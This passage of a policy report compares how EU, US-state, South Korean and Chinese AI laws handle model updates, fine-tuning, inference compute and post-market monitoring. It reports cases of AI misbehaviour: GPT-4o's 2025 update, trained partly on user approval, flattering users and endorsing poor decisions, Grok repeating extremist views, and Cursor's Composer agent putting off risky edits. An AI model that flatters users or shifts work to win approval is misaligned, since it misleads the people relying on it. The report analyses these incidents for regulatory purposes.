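| A system prompt that calls for hate speech | Does not apply | Possibly substantial |

Without such a test, the law has a gap. Suppose a company fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech to make an abusive chatbot. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning, the company used too little computation to become a provider of the model, and the chatbot is not a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg point out that nobody would have to carry out the safety tests the Act otherwise requires for such models. The company could still be liable for damage under other laws, but only after someone had been harmed.

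The legal basis for their test is weaker than the case for having one. They rely on Article 25, which covers modifications of high-risk systems, and extend it to models by analogy. They acknowledge that the Act can be read to impose no duties on those who modify models, and that only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

A scan also depends on the company's ability to predict problems. It would catch the hate-speech chatbot, but few companies would have predicted that examples of insecure code could make a model hostile in general conversation. Short tests before and after fine-tuning would usefully complement the scan. Hacker and Holweg recommend that the original developer test the base model on standard tasks and that the modifying company test the result in its intended setting.

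They also recommend keeping a copy of the base model. If the fine-tuned hiring tool rejects older applicants unusually often, an engineer could run the same applications through the base model. If the pattern disappears, the fine-tuning probably caused it, but if it persists, the original developer may share responsibility. This comparison would help an authority more than a record of how many operations the training took.

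### The boundary between model and system

Because the Act has separate rules for models and systems, a lawyer has to know whether a modification changed the model or another part of the system.

Sun and colleagues count only the trained weights and architecture as the model, so written prompts and stores of documents belong to the system. An adapter, a small set of additional weights that a company trains without changing the original weights, fits better as part of the model. The company can keep the adapter in a separate file or merge it into the original weights with practically the same result, so that choice should not affect who is responsible.

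Prompt tuning is harder to classify. A program learns a series of numbers and places them before the user's input. These numbers are trained parameters, which suggests that they are part of the model, but they work like a written prompt. Pacchiardi and colleagues list prompt tuning as a form of fine-tuning, but they treat better written prompts, tools and repeated sampling as techniques that leave the model unchanged.

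Companies have already defended themselves by arguing that a model is separate from its data. Sun and colleagues describe the case of Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. When regulators argued that it violated privacy, Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of faces. It could keep operating in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ.

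A remedy applied to the system can also leave a problem in the model unfixed. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly because of how OpenAI had collected personal data for training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users. But the model's weights may already have contained traces of the data, which changes to the service would not remove.

### Choosing prompts to avoid a provider's duties

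Suppose an employer wants its hiring tool to favour applicants who resemble its 200 best salespeople. It could fine-tune the model on their applications or paste summaries of them into the standing instructions. Either method could shift the rankings in a similar way and carry over the same bias, for instance a bias towards men if most of the 200 are men.

The employer has a financial reason to choose whichever method brings fewer duties. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. They expect some companies to follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, for example by avoiding roles with heavy duties. When they wrote, they had little direct evidence of this under the Act and drew on older cases, such as a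 car that Chrysler designed for 2001 to count as a light truck under US environmental rules.

Under the rules for models, a written prompt can never cross the one-third threshold because it involves no training. Using a prompt instead of fine-tuning currently gives the employer little extra protection, since its fine-tuning would be far below the threshold anyway. The choice would matter more if the Commission adopted a stricter test for fine-tuning and still treated most prompts as harmless.

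The rules for high-risk systems have no such exception. Any unplanned change that affects compliance can be a substantial modification, so a new prompt can make the employer a provider, just as fine-tuning can. Using a prompt to turn a general chatbot into a hiring tool also changes its purpose. Hacker and Holweg agree that such a chatbot would probably fall under the high-risk rules even if its maker had no duties as a provider of the model.

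Editing a prompt has the practical advantage of attracting less attention than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually leaves a dataset, a bill for computing time and a new set of weights, but anyone with access to the settings page can edit a prompt in a minute. An authority might find out about the edit only if the employer had kept the old versions.

However, encouraging companies to use prompts has some benefit, because text is easier to inspect and correct than weights. Requiring companies to keep dated copies of their prompts, like those Nannini and colleagues propose for agents, would preserve this benefit and make changes harder to hide.

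### Extra computation during use

A company can also make a model more capable without changing its weights or written instructions, by letting it reason for longer or having it produce many answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's threshold for systemic risk excludes the extra computation this takes, because it counts only computation done before deployment.

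Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of software fault in 20% of attempts, and an automatic test can identify a working fix. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The company uses ten times as much computation on each fault, but the training compute stays the same. In a larger example from Ansari, repeated sampling and longer reasoning let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶.

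Using a model can easily take more computation than fine-tuning it. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ for the 70-billion-parameter model. If the hiring tool writes 100 assessments of 1,000 tokens for each of a million applicants, it uses about 1.4 × 10²² operations. That is more than 3,000 times as many as the employer's fine-tuning used, and none of them count towards the one-third threshold.

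Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, exposes a related weakness. Under the guidelines, a company does not have to include the compute used to train the larger model in the smaller model's total. It must count the compute used to generate private training data, but this may be small relative to the abilities the smaller model gains.

Ansari still considers training compute useful for initially selecting models that may need closer attention. Developers can estimate it before training starts, while computation during use depends on millions of later requests and differs between customers. Counting all the computation during use would be difficult, and monitoring individual requests could intrude on users' privacy.

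The behaviour-based test would not fully solve the problem either, because Pacchiardi and colleagues treat repeated sampling as a change outside the model. The provider of a high-risk system has to consider the finished product. If the hiring tool's vendor raises the number of assessments per applicant from one to 100, it has to check how this affects accuracy and fairness. Averaging 100 assessments would make the scores more consistent, but it would also make any underrating of older applicants by the model more consistent.

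## How do laws outside the EU handle later changes?

Laws outside the EU mostly require companies to disclose later changes to an AI system, and rarely to assess the system again. Colorado planned to require a new assessment but dropped the idea in 2026. California and New York require developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a substantially modified version. South Korea requires continuing risk management, and China requires providers to keep an official filing up to date.

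### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado came closest to the EU's approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. It defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Anyone who made such a change became a developer under the act. The deployer had to complete a new impact assessment within 90 days after the modified system became available, and the developer also had 90 days to update a public statement about its systems.

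The act made an exception for systems that keep learning, much like the one in Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act. A change did not count as a modification if it met all of these conditions:

- The system continues to learn after the developer supplies it or the deployer starts using it.
- The change results from that learning.
- The deployer, or a contractor working for it, predetermined the change when completing the initial impact assessment.
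- The technical documentation includes the change.

In the EU, the provider has to plan the changes. Colorado gave this task to the deployer, which for a hiring tool is the employer. This is an odd choice because an employer usually knows less than the vendor about how the tool learns. Most employers would probably have copied the vendor's plan, since the vendor had to supply the information they needed for the assessment.

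Deployers had to repeat the impact assessment at least once a year even if nothing had changed, so a tool that drifted slowly within its plan would still have been reviewed despite the exception. The act's 90-day deadline for assessing a modified system was weaker, because it ran from the date the system became available. An employer that screened 100 applicants a day could have used the modified tool on 9,000 people before the assessment was due.

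### What replaced it

On 14 May 2026, before the act had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill to repeal and replace it. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from the federal government and industry that the act was too prescriptive. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

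The new law, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. It requires no impact assessments. It redefines "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that materially alters what the system is for. If a vendor retrains its hiring tool on biased data, the retraining no longer counts as such a modification, however much discrimination it causes, because the tool still ranks applicants.

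A second trigger, the "material update", partly makes up for this. It covers any new version, including new model parameters or default settings, that the developer knows or should know is likely to materially affect the system's relevant outputs or performance. The developer must notify each deployer of material updates "within a reasonable time". It can do so through public release notes if it also tells deployers directly that it has published them. Developers must keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years.

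The new law drops the exception for continued learning. This again raises the problem of gradual change for the hiring formula that a program refits every night, because no single night's adjustment is likely to affect anyone's result materially. The better reading is that the vendor must notify employers once it should know that the accumulated change matters, although the definition refers to "an update" and does not mention accumulation. Dropping the exception adds little burden for vendors, since a material update now only requires a notice.

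Within 30 days of the decision, the employer must also explain to a rejected applicant what part the technology played and how to request more information, including the version number if there is one. An applicant rejected in June could therefore find out whether the employer used the same version as in January.

### California's compute count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a policy database, shows that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

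A model can therefore become a frontier model after its release. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds two rounds of reinforcement learning of 2 × 10²⁵ each, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ after the second round and the law applies. The law refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning. The most natural reading includes the computation for the model's attempts at each task as well as for adjusting the weights.

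A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it gives others access to a new frontier model, "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report covers practical matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

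The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. They must follow the framework and publish any material change to it, with a justification, within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so outsiders may not know what criterion they use.

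The law leaves the criterion to developers, so a developer that releases small updates every week could compare each version only with the previous one and never find a substantial modification. Also comparing each version with the one in the last published report, much as the FDA expects for medical devices, would close this gap, but the law does not require it. A reasonable argument for leaving the criterion to developers is that they know which changes affect dangerous abilities and a fixed rule would soon be out of date. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates every year to a list of key definitions that includes "frontier model" but not "substantially modified".

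The duty to publish a report also depends on release to third parties, so a developer can use an updated model internally without publishing one. Large developers must still send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Customers who fine-tune a frontier model

Under the definition of a frontier developer, a customer who fine-tunes a frontier model probably does not create a new one, even though the combined computation is above 10²⁶ operations. The definition covers a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that threshold, and the customer has used only a small share of the total.

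SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would have covered a model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That is about seven million times the computation an employer would need to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 applications, so fine-tuning by ordinary customers would not have reached the threshold. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 contains no separate threshold for fine-tuning by anyone other than the model's developer.

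### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* matches California's law in how it counts later training and when it requires a report, and it also leaves large developers to define a substantial modification.

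New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information materially changes. The statement mainly identifies the company, its addresses, its owners and its contacts, so the developer would have to renew it early for a new head office but not for a much more capable model.

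New York and California both require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Hochul's approval memo, which says that a report on an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the original developer's knowledge. This suggests that Hochul expected original developers to report incidents involving modified copies of their models, even when they cannot know what the third party did.

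Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That list does not include fine-tuning, but New York defines a frontier developer in the same words as California, which leads to the same result. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the state office that administers the act can make rules. The office could perhaps use this power to clarify the duties on modified models.

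### Has federal action displaced the state rules?

As of early December 2026, federal action does not appear to have displaced any of these rules, although it has influenced them. The White House issued an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws shortly before New York passed its act, according to the full title of Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. Displacing one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Cooley wrote in March that there was still no federal legislation.

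Political pressure has had more effect so far, since federal complaints contributed to Colorado's repeal of its AI Act. A pending lawsuit by xAI could still delay the new law beyond its planned start on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

California and New York can also designate possible federal rules on incident reporting, so that a developer that follows those rules satisfies the state's own incident rules. This does not apply to transparency reports, so a developer would still have to publish one for a substantially modified model.

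### South Korea and China

South Korea's framework act on AI has no duty triggered specifically by an update. Article 32 applies to systems above a threshold of cumulative training computation, which the government has set at 10²⁶ operations. Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of these systems throughout their life cycle. The word "cumulative" suggests that later training counts toward the threshold, and the life-cycle duty should cover an updated model without anyone having to decide whether it is a new one. But no particular update obliges the company to produce a document that an outsider could check.

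For sensitive uses such as hiring, Article 33 requires a company to examine in advance whether its product is "high-impact" AI. The act itself does not specify when the company must repeat this examination. A general assistant that gradually takes on recruitment work could therefore raise the same difficulty as in the EU.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. These details include the type of algorithm, its field of application and the provider's self-assessment. If they change, the provider must update the filing within ten working days. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply the same procedure to chatbots and similar public services. New weights alone do not require an update, so a provider could argue that the filing is still accurate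 after retraining, although this argument is weaker if the self-assessment no longer describes how the service behaves.

Chinese rules from 2018 require a provider to carry out a security assessment before adding a function that gives its service the capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise people. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to each piece of AI-generated content. A provider must therefore label an updated model's output as before, but the update itself adds no new duty under these rules.

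| Law | Trigger | Who must act | Deadline | Third-party modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 (repealed) | Deliberate change that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination | Deployer reassesses; developer updates its public statement | 90 days after the change | Become developers |
| Colorado 2026 (from January 2027) | Material effect on relevant outputs, or a change of use | Developer notifies deployers | "Reasonable time" | Become developers if they turn a system to a covered use, with an exception for internal use |
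| California SB 53 | Release of a substantially modified frontier model | Frontier developer publishes a report | Before or at release | Not covered unless they use enough computation themselves |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Before or at release | Same as California; the original developer's incident reports may state the limits of its knowledge |
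| South Korea | None specific to updates; risk management above 10²⁶ operations | Company responsible for the system | Continuing | No separate rule in the act |
| China | Change in filed information; new function that can influence the public | Provider of the public service | Ten working days after a change; before launch for a new function | Have duties if they offer a public service themselves |

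### One frontier model, changed twice

Suppose a large American developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and published a transparency report in California. Six months later, it adds 5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning to make the model better at long office tasks. The software company that makes the hiring tool then fine-tunes the updated model on 10,000 past applications and sells the result to employers in Colorado. If the model has 500 billion parameters, the fine-tuning takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

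The model was already above California's threshold, so the first update needs a new report only if it meets the developer's own criterion for a substantial modification. If the developer's framework defines that as a marked rise in the model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the test scores barely change, the developer can release the update without a new one. New York's act would give the same result from January.

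The update may still change how the model ranks job applicants. Colorado's new law covers the developer of a component only if the component was designed, marketed or contracted for use in such decisions. The law usually wouldn't cover the supplier of a general model, so the supplier would have no duty under it to warn the software company. But the software company must notify employers if it should know that the new model will affect rankings. The company would be wise to require advance notice of updates in its contract with the supplier.

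The fine-tuning has no consequences in California or New York, because the software company used only about one three-millionth of the computation needed to reach the legal thresholds. In Colorado, the company is the developer of the hiring tool and must notify employers if the fine-tuning is likely to materially change the tool's results. It can send the notice after the new version is in use, and the law doesn't require anyone to test that version for bias.

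The result is different if an employer fine-tunes the system for its own recruitment. Under Colorado's law, a company that develops a system and uses it only internally is not a developer. The employer would have nobody to notify, and the version number it gives a rejected applicant could be the vendor's, which would not reflect the fine-tuning. The applicant could still rely on Colorado's discrimination law, under which a court would divide fault between the vendor and the employer. The repealed act would have handled this case much better. Fine-tuning on past hires who were mostly men creates a foreseeable risk of discrimination, so the employer would have had to assess its modified tool within 90 days.

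If the companies offered the same products in South Korea, the developer's risk management would have to cover the reinforcement learning, and the software company would have to check whether its hiring tool is high-impact. China's filing rules apply to services that can influence the public, so they would probably not cover the hiring tool if only employers used it.

### What each kind of trigger misses

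In California, New York and South Korea, a developer's duties depend on whether the computation used to train its model exceeds a threshold. A developer can estimate this amount before training, and an authority can check it against computing bills. But Ansari lists several ways to build a very capable model while staying below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and expanding a trained model. A threshold also misses small amounts of training with large effects, such as the fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o give hostile answers.

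Colorado's current definition of a modification depends on whether the system's purpose changes. It covers a general chatbot that someone turns into a hiring tool, even if nobody changes the weights, but it doesn't cover a tool that keeps its purpose and becomes worse at it. China's filing rule has a similar weakness, because a service's behavior can change greatly while its description on file remains accurate.

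Triggers based on effects are closest to what affected people care about, but they are the hardest to apply because somebody has to predict or measure the effect. Colorado used one in 2024 and has another in its new law. California's rule may work this way if a developer defines "substantially modified" by test results. Colorado limits both of its tests to effects a developer could reasonably foresee or should know about, so developers aren't responsible for effects they couldn't reasonably have anticipated. But a vendor that tests very little could also use this limit to argue that it had no reason to expect a problem.

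## What oversight continues once a system is in use?

A hiring tool's results can change considerably without anyone having to assess the tool again. This can happen because the vendor planned the retraining in advance, because the change is too gradual to date, or because the applicants changed rather than the tool. In the EU, applicants then depend on duties that last as long as the tool is in use. Providers of high-risk systems must keep logs, monitor performance and report serious incidents. Developers of the most capable models have comparable duties, and people injured by a product can claim compensation. Most of these duties only help if the provider notices a problem.

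### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the provision reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where the minimum includes the time of each use and the people who checked the result. The vendor of a hiring tool decides what to record. If it logs every applicant's score but not the version of the weights, an investigator could see that scores fell in May but not which update caused the fall. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, which is a short time for tracking gradual change. In the earlier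 example, the formula's weight on experience fell steadily over 200 nights. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted more than two weeks of them before the weight reached its lowest value.

*Article 72*, the European Commission's current text of the rule on post-market monitoring, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the high-risk requirements. This duty covers drift because it applies whatever the cause of a decline in performance. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems. In Schnurr's example of four connected hospital systems, the vendor of the ward alarm would have a reason to check how an update to the risk model affects its alarms.

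A vendor often needs its customers' help to do this. Only the employer knows whom it hired and how well they did the job, and the vendor needs that information to tell whether the rankings are any good. Deployers must pass on relevant information, but the Act leaves the details to the companies.

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, and no authority routinely receives the results. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements start to apply to hiring tools. The original Act provided for a binding template, but the European Union made it voluntary in July 2026 to give providers more flexibility. This change will also make it harder for an authority to compare vendors' monitoring.

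Providers must report serious incidents without waiting for a request. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count as such a breach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

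The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. A tool that learns every night could destroy evidence of the cause by updating itself, so a careful provider would save a copy of the weights and any stored notes as soon as it suspected an incident.

Employers and other deployers must inform the provider of a serious incident. If they cannot reach the provider, they must report the incident themselves. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that, under draft guidance the Commission published in September 2025, a provider that does not answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable.

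| Duty | Who acts | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | The provider builds the logging; provider and deployer keep the logs they control | Authorities, on request |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | The provider, with data from deployers | Authorities, on request |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | The provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | The authority of the country where the incident occurred, which notifies the Commission |
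| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Certain deployers, such as public bodies | The national authority |

A change can directly trigger only the last duty in the table. A city council that uses the hiring tool will have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. Most private employers will not have this duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

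The 2026 amendments gave some supervision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. It is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large online platforms. If one of these systems is high-risk, its provider must send any incident reports to the AI Office, which passes them on to a national authority. An update can therefore change who supervises a product. If the hiring company replaced its rented language model with a general-purpose model of its own, supervision would move from the national authorities to the AI Office.

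### Gradual harm and older products

Incident reporting is designed for events, and a gradual change may not produce an obvious one. For example, the formula refitted every night began to reject one experienced applicant on the hundredth night. Older people usually have more experience, so the falling weight on experience could amount to age discrimination. A vendor that reviewed the formula every 90 nights would notice on night 180, and could then take up to 15 days to report. If employers together screened 100 applicants a day, 9,500 people would have applied in the 95 days between the change and the report.

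The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. Reporting could provide early warning across companies, since an authority that receives similar reports from three vendors may suspect a shared model, but within one company the report comes only after the harm.

Articles 72 and 73 do not yet protect job applicants. Digital Policy Alert gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which they apply, but both concern high-risk systems. The rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so until then its vendor has nothing to report under either article.

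Many tools will stay outside the rules even after that date. The grace period for products already on the market also covers the continuing duties, so the vendor of an older tool would not have to keep logs, monitor the tool or report incidents under the Act until it significantly changed the tool's design. Sparing the vendor a redesign is a weak reason to exempt it from reporting discrimination it already knows about.

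### When a model's safety report needs updating

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have duties of their own, such as evaluating their models and reporting serious incidents. They can choose to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to fulfil these duties.

A signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages risk in general, and a Model Report, which explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable. The company must carry out a full risk assessment before it releases a model, and afterwards run lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses. It might define these by elapsed time, extra training, the number of users or new abilities to act.

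Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold. The examples include further training, access to new tools, more computation during use, and changed uses of the model. This test is broader than the one-third threshold for new models, which depends only on training. It also covers a model that becomes more dangerous because someone connects it to a bank's payment system, even though its weights stay the same.

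| Event | What the provider must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger point that the provider has set | Lighter tests, which may be automatic | At that point |
| A deliberate change that undermines the safety case | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Before releasing the change |
| Another development that undermines it, such as a new use | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Within a reasonable time after learning of it |
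| Six months since the last report, for the provider's most capable models | Updated Model Report, with some exceptions | Every six months |
| Twelve months on the market, or earlier doubts about the Framework | Review of the Framework | Every year, or sooner |
| A serious incident | Report to the AI Office and national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The provider doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, which keeps the burden reasonable for providers that update often. Each updated report needs a version number and a changelog, so the AI Office can see how the provider justified a series of small changes.

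ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists incident reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code also sets deadlines of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 10 days for deaths. Its drafters recognised that evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident, so signatories must keep relevant records beforehand.

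Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed poor decisions and encouraged angry or impulsive feelings. Users soon shared examples online. Late on 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

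OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) traces the model's flattery to training. The company had made several changes that each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes probably weakened the main reward that had limited it.

For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight *w* in the total reward, the frank answer receives 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* and the flattering one receives 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*. The flattering answer receives the higher reward once *w* exceeds one third. If *w* is just below one third, a small increase can therefore reverse what the model learns. OpenAI has not published its weights.

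OpenAI did test the update, and its standard evaluations looked good. A trial group of users also liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The company had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Afterwards, it promised to announce even small updates and to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

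If a signatory did the same to a current model, the Code would require a full assessment before release only when the company had grounds to believe the change undermined its safety case. OpenAI did not believe this, because its tests had missed the problem. Once it understood what had happened, it would have had to consider whether it needed to update its report, but by then it had restored the old version.

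The duty also concerns systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under the Code, every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Widespread flattery could arguably contribute to manipulation or to a risk to public health. But a provider could also reasonably regard it as a defect in the product's personality, in which case the provider would not owe an updated report.

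### Grok's instructions in July 2025

When Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X in July 2025, nobody had retrained the model. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to software that prepared the input for Grok's account on X. The update restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then repeated extremist views from users' posts. Users had been circulating Grok's posts for hours before xAI switched off the account's replies on the afternoon of 8 July. According to xAI, the faulty software had by then run for 16 hours, since the night of 7 July.

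The AI Act's main duties fit this case poorly. Grok on X was not a high-risk system, so Articles 12, 72 and 73 would not apply. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter in 2025, but that chapter covers models, not systems. When signatories assess a model's risks, they must still consider the foreseeable effects of the surrounding software. New instructions could therefore count, on a generous reading, as a material change in how the model is used. But a company could argue, often correctly, that a few offensive instructions did not undermine its case on the risks from weapons or loss of control.

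| Duty today | An update like GPT-4o's | A change like Grok's |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk logs, monitoring and reports | No, if the chatbot is not high-risk | No, for the same reason |
| Updated Model Report before release | Only if the provider recognises that the update undermines its safety case | Unlikely for a short edit to the instructions |
| Incident report under the Code | Only if serious harm follows | Possible if the posts amount to a breach of fundamental rights |
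| Product liability | Possible for a medically recognised injury | Not for the offence alone |

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, fits Grok better because X is a very large platform. Such platforms must assess the risks of their services every year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Editing an instruction probably doesn't count as introducing a function, but a later change to Grok raised this issue. Around the end of 2025, X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok, and users generated sexualised images of real people, including children. X restricted the feature in stages during January. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation, partly into whether X had assessed the risks before introducing Grok's functions.

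The affair also influenced the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to produce such images, and systems for which they are a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the European Union's explanation of the rule, providers should also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The ban applies whichever update made the images possible, so there is no need to decide whether a new button is a substantial modification. This approach works only for harms that legislators can describe in advance, which few people would have done for flattery.

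In all three cases, outsiders noticed the problem at least as quickly as the company or provided much of the evidence. At Cursor, by contrast, the company's own engineers discovered that Composer was putting off risky edits. They were monitoring how often the agent edited code, which is easier to measure than flattery.

### Compensation for harm by a product that learns

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive expressly treats software as a product. Whether software counted as one was disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces.

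When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises the change, or can still supply updates.

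Suppose the table saw described earlier had a camera that kept learning, and after a year the camera no longer recognised hands in grey gloves. If the saw was connected to the internet and the manufacturer could update it, the manufacturer could not escape liability by proving that the camera worked perfectly on the day of sale. If the saw learned offline and nobody could update it, the case would be less clear, because the manufacturer could argue that its control ended at the sale. The injured person's best reply would be that a safety camera that could learn to stop recognising hands was defective from the start, and the preamble supports that argument.

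Manufacturers are also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control, although member states may limit this defence. A company might use it for an AI agent whose drift nobody can trace, but the argument would be hard to sustain if a simple repeated test would have revealed the problem.

Under the directive, courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a manufacturer refuses. A claimant can obtain the same presumption by showing that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the preamble gives missing logs as an example. A provider of a high-risk system that ignores the record-keeping rules in Article 12 could therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

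Many people affected by AI will have no claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify on their own, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on equality law. If a flattering chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking their medicine and their illness worsened as a result, they could have a claim, but they would have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm or persuade a court to presume it.

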